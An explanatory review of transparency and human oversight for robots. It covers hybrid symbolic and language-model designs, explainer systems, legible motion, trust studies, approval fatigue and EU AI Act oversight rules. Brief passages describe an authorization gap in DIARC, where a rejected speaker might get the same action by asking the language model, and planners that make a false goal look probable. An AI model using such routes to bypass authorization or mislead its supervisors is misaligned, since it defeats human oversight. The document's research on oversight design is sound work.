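Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how much worse an error is than an unfinished task. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, a symbolic robot completes 600 and makes 2 dangerous errors, while a flexible robot completes 900 and makes 12. The flexible robot completes 300 more tasks but makes 10 more errors. It is the better choice only if one error does less harm than 30 completed tasks do good, which might be true of a broken plate but not of a crushed hand.

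These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet measured real ones for two such robots on the same job, but they show how the case for symbolic reasoning could weaken. If a better model cut the flexible robot's dangerous errors from 12 to 5, the symbolic robot would be the better choice only if each extra error outweighed 100 completed tasks. If it cut them to 2, the flexible robot would be just as safe and far more useful, and the symbolic robot's only advantage would be that people could find out why it acted.

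Being able to trace a robot's decisions can also reduce errors. If a supervisor can trace an accident to one faulty rule, a developer can correct the rule and the same accident need not happen again. A developer can retrain a learned model or add an instruction, but then has to test whether the error is gone and whether new ones have appeared. Traceability helps most with errors that recur and least where the first error would be catastrophic. In those cases, a proof of safety or a reliable way to stop the robot would help the supervisor more than an explanation.

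## Combining symbolic reasoning with learned components

A robot's designers can use symbolic reasoning for some of its decisions and learned models for the rest. How much of a decision a supervisor can trace depends largely on which part makes the final choice. A symbolic reasoner may choose each action and leave the movement to learned skills. A language model may instead choose the actions and call on a symbolic system to carry out its requests. In a third arrangement, a language model writes rules in advance, and a symbolic system later runs them without the model.

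| Design | What a supervisor can trace | Where the trace stops |
|---|---|---|
| A symbolic reasoner calls learned skills | Why the robot chose the action | How a detector produced a fact, and how a skill moved the arm |
| A language model calls a symbolic robot system | Whether the action was allowed, and what happened when the robot tried it | Why the model requested it |
| A language model writes rules for a symbolic system | Which rules led to the action | Why the model wrote those rules |

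### A symbolic reasoner in charge

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, where both workers and the regulator have to trust the robot. A belief-desire-intention agent makes the executive decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next. Its beliefs are logical statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. People write its plans in advance, and the agent picks one that suits its beliefs. Learned models handle narrower tasks, such as classifying what the camera sees.

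The agent and an explainer, which answers people's questions, form a "Central Executive". All other components must send it their information. Two components may exchange data directly to save time, but only if the Central Executive receives a copy. The explainer can therefore store each belief with the sensor data behind it, a link missing from the trace of the robot that drove into the crate.

In their example, a rover patrols a store of steel drums and takes radiation readings. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer answers that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles. It can add the camera image so the operator can check whether the way to B is blocked.

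An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The explainer tells the agent to go to X as a dry run. The plan fails because the map places X closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go, and the explainer reports that condition as the answer. The dry run has to be disconnected from the motors, as Debrief's replays were from the flight simulator. Otherwise, asking about a waypoint that no rule forbids might send the rover there.

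Developers can also prove properties of such an agent. For Gwendolen, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents, a model checker examines the same program that will run on the robot, so developers avoid the hand translation that made checking Soar and ACT-R agents laborious.

Luckcuck and colleagues had built none of this, so they have no evidence that operators would understand the answers. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) comes closer to providing it. In one scenario, someone asks a robot to load cups into the dishwasher. The robot opens the dishwasher before picking up the cups, because it can't open it while holding anything. Thirty-three people read scenarios like this and rated the usefulness of six types of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that named the key condition averaged 4.38, those that listed many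 of the robot's beliefs 3.88, and those that gave only the overall goal 1.59. The participants were people at universities who never saw the robot move, and they rated usefulness, so the results don't show which explanation people understood best.

Wang and colleagues also programmed the agent to explain only surprising actions. It keeps a list of pairs of consecutive actions that people expect, explains an action if the pair is not on the list, and then adds the pair. This spares people from hearing the same explanation repeatedly, but the agent will not explain the action the next time the same pair occurs, even if its reason has changed.

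*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2026) applies a similar division to vision-language-action models. An explicit graph holds the steps of a task, their order and the conditions for branching, while the learned model performs each short skill. If such a robot were handling surgical instruments, its supervisor could read from the graph which step it was on and why that step followed the last, but not why the gripper closed where it did.

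A symbolic planner may also get some of its goals from a language model. Sridharan describes a household agent that uses a language model to predict which tasks people are likely to request soon, then plans for the current and predicted tasks together. If the agent took out a frying pan while making coffee, the faithful explanation would be that the language model had predicted a request for breakfast. A supervisor who heard only "to prepare breakfast" might think someone had asked for breakfast.

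In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), explicit rules determine which actions are possible at each step, and a model builds its plan from those actions. The rules can show why an action was possible, but not why the model chose it over the others.

### A language model in charge

In *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols*, Scheutz and Krause make DIARC's actions available to language models through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for finding and calling outside software. Each tool in the protocol has a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The description may include the condition that an object must be within reach, but the protocol does not enforce it.

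DIARC checks the actions a language model requests before the robot carries them out. If someone asks for the blue bottle, the model first calls a tool named findObject with the words "blue bottle". DIARC searches the camera view and returns an identifier, such as physobj_7, which the model passes to the pickUp tool. DIARC treats the pickUp call as a goal and checks that the bottle is visible and reachable before the robot moves. If something now hides the bottle, DIARC can report not(visible(physobj_7)), and the model can search again or ask the person for help.

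In the ship-maintenance experiment, language models often acted without meeting a requirement they had read. DIARC runs its check regardless of what the model has read, but the check cannot catch a request that is permissible yet mistaken. Suppose someone asks for something to clean the table with, and the model requests a bottle of cooking oil. The bottle is visible and reachable, so DIARC picks it up. DIARC's trace starts with the request for physobj_7, so any reason for choosing that bottle has to come from the language model.

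The pickUp code that Scheutz and Krause print has two further gaps. The tool returns only the goal's status, so developers would have to add the reason for a failure. Its only input is the object's identifier, so DIARC does not receive the identity of the person making the request. DIARC normally checks first whether the speaker is allowed to give the order. Without the speaker's identity, someone whose order DIARC would reject might get the same result by asking the language model. Scheutz and Krause list authorization among the remaining problems.

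Supervision is easier at the level of TRADE, the software that carries messages between DIARC's components. Developers can add a check that runs before or after any message takes effect. In a hypothetical warehouse, a language model delegates a delivery to a robot whose route crosses a restricted corridor. A monitoring component blocks the delivery and reports the rule that forbids it, and the model then requests another route. The log also records the blocked attempt, which an investigator could not discover from the robot's movements alone.

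Scheutz and Krause tested the connection with Qwen3, a small open model they ran on their own equipment. They report that Qwen3 readily used the two tools in the right order and that DIARC caught requests it could not carry out, but they give no counts. They propose measuring how often the system identifies the right object and how often it blocks an unsafe request.

### Rules that a language model writes

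When a language model writes the rules beforehand, it takes no part in the robot's decisions at run time and the supervisor gets an ordinary symbolic trace, but someone has to check whether the rules are right.

In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting agent between the two architectures, six times in each direction. They report syntax error rates in the first outputs of 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R. (No whole number out of six gives 72%, so that figure cannot be the share of attempts with an error.) ChatGPT also used buffers that do not exist. Experts reviewed the output and requested corrections, over an average of 2.5 rounds from ACT-R to Soar and 2.2 from Soar to ACT-R, after which every translation ran and counted correctly.

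The study appeared in November 2026 but used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models. It also did not measure whether correcting the translations took less time than writing the agents by hand.

Its findings about structure should remain valid longer. Soar has built-in ways to rank operators and handle impasses, while an ACT-R agent needs extra rules to do both. The two agents produce the same counts by different steps, so a developer who used the ACT-R version to explain a Soar robot's decision would be describing a different program.

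Soar can do part of the reviewing itself. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 100 puzzles about measuring water with unmarked jugs. One language model writes Soar rules, Soar runs them, and a second model reads the record of the run and suggests corrections. The table gives the results for the model Qwen Max.

| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Average decisions per solution |
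|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Language model, no example | 0% | 0% | – |
| Language model, one example | 66% | 47% | 20,670 |
| Language model, with feedback from Soar | 91% | 87% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions averaged 8 decisions. The hand-written rules were deliberately basic, so a skilled Soar programmer would probably have done much better. The same rules served as the example in the third row, so the model did worse than the rules it was copying. Removing the second model from the full system lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points.

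Running the rules exposes those that fail, but not those that work only in the case being tested. For jugs of 4 and 9 litres and a target of 2, the system produced a preference for filling the smaller jug. A trace would accurately show this preference, but a reader still could not tell whether it makes sense for other jugs. Developers could store the second model's suggestions with the rules so that reviewers can at least see what each rule was meant to achieve.

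*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) applies the idea to robot manipulation. A vision-language model receives one expert demonstration and writes the conditions and effects of each action in a standard planning language. A symbolic planner then works out the steps. On household and engine-maintenance tasks, this method succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a vision-language model planned directly. The more readable method did worse in Toropov's test of GPT-6 Astra, but the *PDDL-ART* results show that readability does not always reduce performance.

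Even when a machine writes the rules, numerical utilities can still determine which rule fires. *NL2CA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned interviews with drivers into ACT-R-style rules, then adjusted each rule's utility according to how well the agent's decisions matched those of real drivers. The method relies on this step to deal with faulty rules, which stay in the program but are chosen less often than better ones. With the paper's settings, a rule with a utility of 0 would still fire about once in 1,200 times when competing with a rule with a utility of 10. A reviewer could eliminate that risk by deleting the faulty rule.

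### Explaining a robot with several kinds of component

Someone who asks "Why didn't you bring it?" usually does not know whether the planner, the navigation software or another module was at fault. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each of five modules on a TIAGo service robot its own explainer. Language models explain the task planner and the navigation logs, and a fixed template covers speech timeouts. A causal model identifies what would have had to be different for a request for human help to succeed. The explainer for the fifth module, which recommends pizzas, ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice.

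A selector decides which explainer answers a question. If a module has reported a failure or the plan is invalid, the selector picks the corresponding explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

The researchers set up 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a robot still plugged into its charger. They ran each with three versions of the task and asked three questions about each run, which gave 180 explanations per method. Because they had arranged the situations themselves, they could check each explanation against the true cause rather than only against a log.

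| Measure | HEXAR | One language model reading all logs | All five explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Accurate: true cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 seconds | 7.86 seconds | 10.05 seconds |

Selecting the relevant explainer can keep false causes out of an explanation. When the robot was plugged in, the merged version correctly explained that charging had disabled navigation, but falsely added that the robot's plan had also been wrong. HEXAR used only the navigation explainer and gave only the true cause.

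Three of the paper's authors rated the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one. They disagreed on only about 1% of their judgements, but independent raters would have been better. The 180 explanations came from just 20 situations in one home setting. The single language model did especially badly in the eight situations that involved asking people for help, but it was competitive on planning and navigation, so a robot with other modules might benefit less. All three methods used Phi-4, a model small enough for a home computer, and a stronger model might narrow the gap. Love and colleagues ran no user study, so it is unknown whether the more accurate explanations would help anyone supervise the robot.

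The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases, but each situation had only one cause. As built, it picks a single explainer, so if a robot had both a faulty plan and a blocked path, the person would hear about only one of them.

### Does anyone need to know why a grasp failed?

None of HEXAR's five modules controlled a gripper, and Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues would not try to explain one that did. In *Explaining Explaining*, they consider it "pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm", and recommend learned methods for motor control because nobody needs those movements explained.

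In one demonstration, a simulated drone and ground vehicle look for a man's lost keys. Display panels show how the vehicle interpreted his request, why it asked where he had last seen the keys, and what it planned to do. The panels don't show what drives the robots' movements or how the robots search each zone. If a robot drove past the keys without detecting them, the man would learn that it had searched the zone and found nothing, but not whether to send it back.

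Nirenburg and colleagues are right that a list of joint angles would be useless to most supervisors. But "Why did you drop the mug?" is a different question from "How did you move your arm?", and the answer determines what to do next. A gripper with two fingers can hold an object if

mg ≤ 2μF

where m is the object's mass, g is gravity, μ is the friction between finger and object, and F is the force of each finger. With a force of 10 newtons and a friction of 0.3, the gripper can hold 6 newtons, enough for a 0.5-kilogram mug, which weighs 4.9. The mug will slip if a worn motor halves the force, if water halves the friction, or if someone has filled the mug so that it weighs 7.8 newtons. Someone then has to repair the gripper, dry the mug or empty it, although all three failures look the same. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses these same causes (weak grip, extra mass and low friction)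 to produce grasp failures in a simulator.

Robots controlled by language models often fail to find such causes themselves. In one task from *LEAF* (2026), the robot had to remove a transparent lid, and the models never removed it in 36 retries. Given the cause, Opus succeeded in three of four attempts. In another task, GPT-6 Astra and Opus had to slide a card off a shelf by its unweighted end. After failing with the weighted end, they used it again in 10 of 11 retries, but they succeeded in all nine attempts when given the cause. The samples are small, and someone else supplied the diagnosis. Still, the diagnosis was a plain fact about a lid or a card, which a supervisor could have understood and passed on without knowing about motor control.

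A robot can sometimes recover from a failure without fully diagnosing it. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) studied two-handed tasks and found that failures with two causes were repaired only when the robot corrected both. But within two attempts, a simple policy did as well as one that knew the true cause. The simple policy checked only whether the hands' actions had overlapped in time, tried the matching correction, and applied both corrections if that failed. This is reasonable for a stiff lock, which can be tried again, but not for a glass, which may break on the first attempt.

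People also seem to want such explanations, which matters because Nirenburg and colleagues hold that robots should explain whatever their users want explained. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of a medical robot that failed to retrieve items, 63.9% of users preferred the robot to tell them openly about the failure. An earlier study of a pick-and-place robot, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), found that non-experts chose better remedies when the explanation included the context of the failure as well as the failed action.

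The motor skill can stay opaque as long as the robot records its inputs and outputs. Sridharan describes a robot arm that predicts its sensor readings at each moment and adjusts its control when the real ones differ. If such an arm expected a load of 4.9 newtons and measured 7.8, it could report that the mug was heavier than expected. If the load was as expected but the grip force was low, the gripper would be the likely cause, and if both were as expected, the mug was probably slippery. In Luckcuck and colleagues' design, these readings would reach the explainer automatically because every component has to send its information there.

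## Whether people can read a robot's intentions

A robot can store its goal as a readable statement, such as deliver(tray, kitchen), while its supervisor believes it is heading for the storeroom. The stored goal helps her only if she understands it while she still has time to act. She may work it out from the robot's movement, hear it in an announcement or read it on a display.

### How movement reveals a goal

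People generally expect a robot to move efficiently. If a movement would be a long detour on the way to one object, they conclude that the robot is probably going to another. Dragan and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for how probable each goal G seems to an observer:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−D(G))

D(G) = C(path so far) + C(best route from here to G) − C(best route from the start to G)

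C is the cost of a movement, and D(G) is the extra cost of the robot's detour if G is its goal. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G before the movement began. The sign ∝ means the observer scales the results so that the probabilities of all possible goals add up to 1.

The legibility score of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, with more weight on early moments:

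Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the duration of the movement, so the weight T − t falls steadily to zero at the end. Researchers still use this formula; *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for instance, applies it with path length as the cost.

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. The hand is going for the green cup, on the left. It can move straight there, or it can first swing out to a point 15 centimetres left of the centre line. In the table, path length is measured in units of 5 centimetres, the hand moves at a constant speed, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets.

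| | Straight path | Path that swings left |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 41.2 cm | 45.6 cm |
| Distance to the green cup, once the hand is 20 cm forward | 20.6 cm | 20.6 cm |
| Distance to the red cup at that point | 25.0 cm | 32.0 cm |
| Probability of the green cup at that point | 71% | 91% |
| Legibility score | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The straight path is the most efficient, but halfway along it the hand is only 4.4 centimetres nearer to the green cup than to the red one. The other path is 11% longer, and halfway along it the difference is 11.4 centimetres. The scores depend on the unit used for path length. They would fall to 0.58 and 0.64 if 10 centimetres counted as one unit, so scores are comparable only for paths measured on the same scale.

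A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a path could depart from what an observer expects. New users read the robot's goal better when it moved within that limit, but movement beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot intended.

Legible movement, within suitable limits, seems to help people work with a robot. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that legible and predictable movement improved performance in a physical task that people and a robot shared, and that people trusted the robot more or felt more comfortable with it. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since a planner that can make the robot's true goal look probable can also make a false goal look probable.

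Scoring a whole path means planning ahead, which does not suit a robot that has to respond to a person from moment to moment. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) therefore scores single actions, for robots that help a person steer. It takes the goal the robot has inferred and the alternative goal most easily confused with it, and compares how likely the action would be if the person wanted each one. If the action is more likely under the alternative, it would probably mislead the person about what the robot is trying to do.

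### Announcing the goal before moving

A supervisor who already expects one action needs clearer movement to recognise another. Suppose she has just watched the robot collect several red cups and thinks there is an 80% chance that it will take the red one again. When the robot is halfway along the straight path, she would give the green cup only a 38% chance, compared with 71% on the swinging path.

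The supervisor may also have too little time to stop the robot. At 20 centimetres per second, the swinging hand is furthest out after 1.25 seconds and reaches the cup after 2.3 seconds. If the supervisor recognises the goal when the hand is furthest out and then takes 1.5 seconds to press stop, the hand will already have reached the cup.

She can learn a symbolic goal before the motors start, because software can turn it into a sentence such as "I am going to pick up the green cup". In the formula, the announcement changes P(G) itself, so the movement only has to confirm the goal.

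Movement is still a useful check. If the robot has attached the symbol for the green cup to the red one, the announcement will name the wrong cup while the hand goes towards the real target. A supervisor can notice this mismatch by comparing the announcement with the movement, but not by reading the trace alone.

Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, tested a robot that said aloud which behaviour it had selected. Observers understood the robot significantly better when it spoke than when it was silent, and the improvement was comparable to that from a visual display. But *Using Other Minds*, a thesis on robot transparency, reports that a talking robot made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood its behaviour, and suggests that talking robots might therefore deceive people more easily than silent ones.

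### Understanding, trust and catching errors

A supervisor who understands a robot better may still trust it too much or overlook its mistakes. Studies of transparency differ in whether they measured understanding, trust or the ability to notice mistakes.

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) measured how well people understood a robot's behaviour. The small tracked robot, R5, roamed a pen looking for people. Its control program ranks six drives, such as avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save the battery, and a more urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. A live display showed these drives and highlighted the active ones. Forty-five people watched a video of the robot and 55 watched it in person at a science centre in Bristol. About half of each group saw the display. They all described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher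 who did not know which group they belonged to marked the answers.

Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI through Robot Architecture Transparency*, also measured whether people could get a robot to do a job. They designed a control architecture called FAMILIAR to be easy for non-experts to follow. It selects one behaviour at a time, and each behaviour, much like a production rule, has preconditions, such as a person being visible. Eighty-one people had up to 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in an apartment. One group saw a live display of which preconditions held and which behaviour was running, another first programmed the robot's behaviours in a visual editor, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

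In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a simulated robot scouted eight buildings and told its human partner whether each was safe. The partner could take time to put on protective gear before entering, but entering a dangerous building without it restarted the mission. One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of its recommendations was wrong. The robot gave its recommendation alone, with its confidence as a percentage, or with a report from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The analysis covered 140 people.

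*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), by the same researchers, describes a fourth version in which the robot reported only its chemical sensor and camera. The two papers share much of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

The table compares each group with people who did not get the extra information. The figures from Wang and colleagues are for the robot with the faulty camera, and participants in that study rated their own understanding.

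| Extra information | Understanding | Trust | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortham and colleagues: live display, on video | 1.86 → 3.39 out of 6 | – | – |
| Wortham and colleagues: live display, in person | 1.89 → 3.52 out of 6 | – | – |
| Hindemith and colleagues: live display | No significant gain | – | 65% → 81% |
| Hindemith and colleagues: visual programming | 35% → 70% on questions about behaviours | – | 65% → 60% |
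| Wang and colleagues: confidence | 3.66 → 5.51 out of 7 | 4.31 → 6.15 out of 7 | 52% → 97% |
| Wang and colleagues: three sensors | 3.66 → 5.71 out of 7 | 4.31 → 6.07 out of 7 | 52% → 94% |
| Wang and colleagues: two sensors | 3.66 → 4.46 out of 7 | 4.31 → 4.28 out of 7 | 52% → 43% |

Wortham and colleagues' display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's descriptions, but the descriptions made with it earned only a little over half the marks. Some participants with degrees in science or engineering thought the robot was mapping the room, and one suspected it was about to throw something into a bucket. Among those who watched in person, 89% of people with the display said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50% of people without it. Given the marks, some of them were probably too confident. The study did not test whether anyone could spot a fault or stop the robot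 in time.

The results from Hindemith and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their knowledge test had three options per question, so guessing would score 33%. People who neither programmed the robot nor saw the live display scored 39%, though all participants had watched a video of more than eight minutes about the architecture. Programming the robot taught people more about its behaviours but did not help them complete the task. Of the 18 people who failed to teach the robot even one area, 14 were in the groups that had to program it, many of whom struggled with the editor or ran out of time. More people succeeded with the live display, but the difference between 17 of 21 and 13 of 20 could easily be due to chance.

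People who completed the task knew more about the architecture, which Hindemith and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge improves interaction. But they tested knowledge after the task, when people who succeeded had seen more of the robot's behaviours, so success may have increased their knowledge. Many of the people who did not complete the task treated the robot as a chatbot, or told it to follow them and never gave the second command that would have made it learn the area.

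Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that information can help people catch a robot's errors. Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right in about 83% of decisions, but would have walked unprotected into the dangerous buildings it missed. People who received no explanation were right in only 72%, because they had learned that the robot made mistakes but could not tell which recommendations were wrong. People who saw the robot's confidence were right in 92%, because conflicting sensor readings lowered that confidence when the camera failed.

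The confidence figure showed nothing about how the robot worked, yet people who received it felt they understood its decisions. Wang and colleagues find this concerning because these people could not have known that the camera needed repair. The report from three sensors was about as useful for deciding, and it also gave people a chance to find the fault. If the microphone picked up hostile voices while the camera detected nobody, the camera was a likely source of the problem.

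The report from two sensors was just as truthful, but it did not help people decide what to do. When the camera reported no gunmen, they still could not tell whether it had missed some. Their success rate and trust were no higher than with no explanation. A decision trace that omits the evidence for its facts could have the same weakness.

These results come from people recruited online, nearly all without relevant experience, who worked with a simulated robot. Wang and colleagues also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from the groups that received explanations. They made up about one in nine of the people in those groups. If the extra reading drove some of them away, the remaining participants may have been unusually patient.

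Questionnaires could make such studies easier to compare. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire, developed with 1,223 participants, whose 26 statements cover how illegible, explainable and predictable a robot seems. However, it measures what people think they understand, so a robot with fluent but false explanations could score well. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Hase and Bansal that tested whether people could predict what an agent would do. The explanations people considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict its behaviour.

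### Overtrust and overload

When the faulty robot gave either useful kind of explanation, people in the reconnaissance study trusted it almost as much as the robot that never made a mistake. They rated its ability at about 6.1 out of 7 on average, against 6.2 to 6.6 for the perfect robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful, which would justify some extra trust. People's decisions improved too. But the high trust could have become dangerous if the explanations had been wrong more often, or if people had stopped reading them.

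People sometimes follow a robot they have good reason to doubt. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Salem and colleagues in which people complied with an incompetent robot when the consequences seemed fairly trivial. The convoy experiment with RoboLeader also found that people could show more trust and make worse decisions when they received a true but ambiguous detail.

A robot can also explain itself at the wrong time. Nayyar and colleagues (2020) studied robots that guide people out of a building in an emergency. Explanations might persuade people to follow the robot, but they might also slow the evacuation. Human emergency workers learn to avoid conversation for that reason. An evacuation robot should probably say "Exit this way" rather than give a truthful account of how it ruled out the other routes.

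A supervisor can also stop paying attention over a long shift, because most of what she sees is normal. Suppose a robot asks for approval every two minutes and is right 99% of the time. In an eight-hour shift she receives 240 requests, of which two or three are wrong. If she approves them all without reading, she will still be right 99% of the time, and on a quiet day she will have no sign that she has stopped paying attention.

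Recent evidence on this problem comes mainly from software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on software agents, argues that oversight can wear down the person who does it. Users who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop looking closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They may also accept a wrong suggestion because it came from the machine (automation bias), and over time may lose the skills needed to take over. The paper traces this last concern to Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

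Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A supervisor who reads a robot's announced goal makes the same assumption. This assumption is safer when the robot executes the steps it displays, as DIARC does with an action script, than when a separate program writes the plan for people to read.

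A robot's supervisor may suffer less from some of these effects than a programmer, since people usually read movement faster than code, but she may also suffer more because she cannot undo a collision. Researchers would have to observe people supervising real robots for whole shifts to find out, because the robot studies above lasted minutes or, at most, an hour and a half.

### What an effective supervisor needs

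In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to supervise software that graded students' answers. The specialists had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of error the system was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role and work that made a real contribution.

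The results come from four small workshops rather than a comparison of error rates, but they suggest that a robot should not ask its supervisor to approve every step. Explicit action scripts could help developers choose the few steps that need approval. A DIARC robot's script includes both the action and the object, so the robot could pick up mugs on its own authority but ask before handing anyone a knife. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. These measures would also suit robots, if the robot can wait safely.

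Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. The supervisor must be able to change what happens, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. A decision trace helps mainly with the second condition. She may understand exactly why a robot is about to turn and still be unable to stop it in time because her stop command takes effect two metres too late.

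In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight of AI systems in general by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways a person can achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. By this standard, the reconnaissance study is more informative than the study of R5's display, because it measured whether people avoided harm. People given the robot's confidence figures made better decisions than someone who simply obeyed the robot, but nobody tested how well they would have done without one.

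Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm. They therefore separate real-time supervision from developers' later work, such as looking for patterns of failure and redesigning the system. Afterwards, a developer could compare the traces of a hundred failed deliveries and look for a rule they share.

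### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Gaube and colleagues, this oversight is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Mitchell and colleagues say overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, override or disregard the outputs, and intervene. Not every robot is high-risk, and the requirement may not cover one that only clears mugs. The Act applies from different dates to different kinds of high-risk system, and the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone those dates, so a robot's builders have to check the timetable in force for their category.

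A decision trace alone would not satisfy Article 14. It could help an overseer interpret an output, and it might reveal an anomaly if she had time to read it. She would also need a way to stop or overrule the robot that is fast enough for the speed at which it moves, and working conditions that keep her alert enough to use it. A readable trace could even encourage automation bias if its rules are clear but one of its facts is false, as with the robot that drove into the transparent crate.
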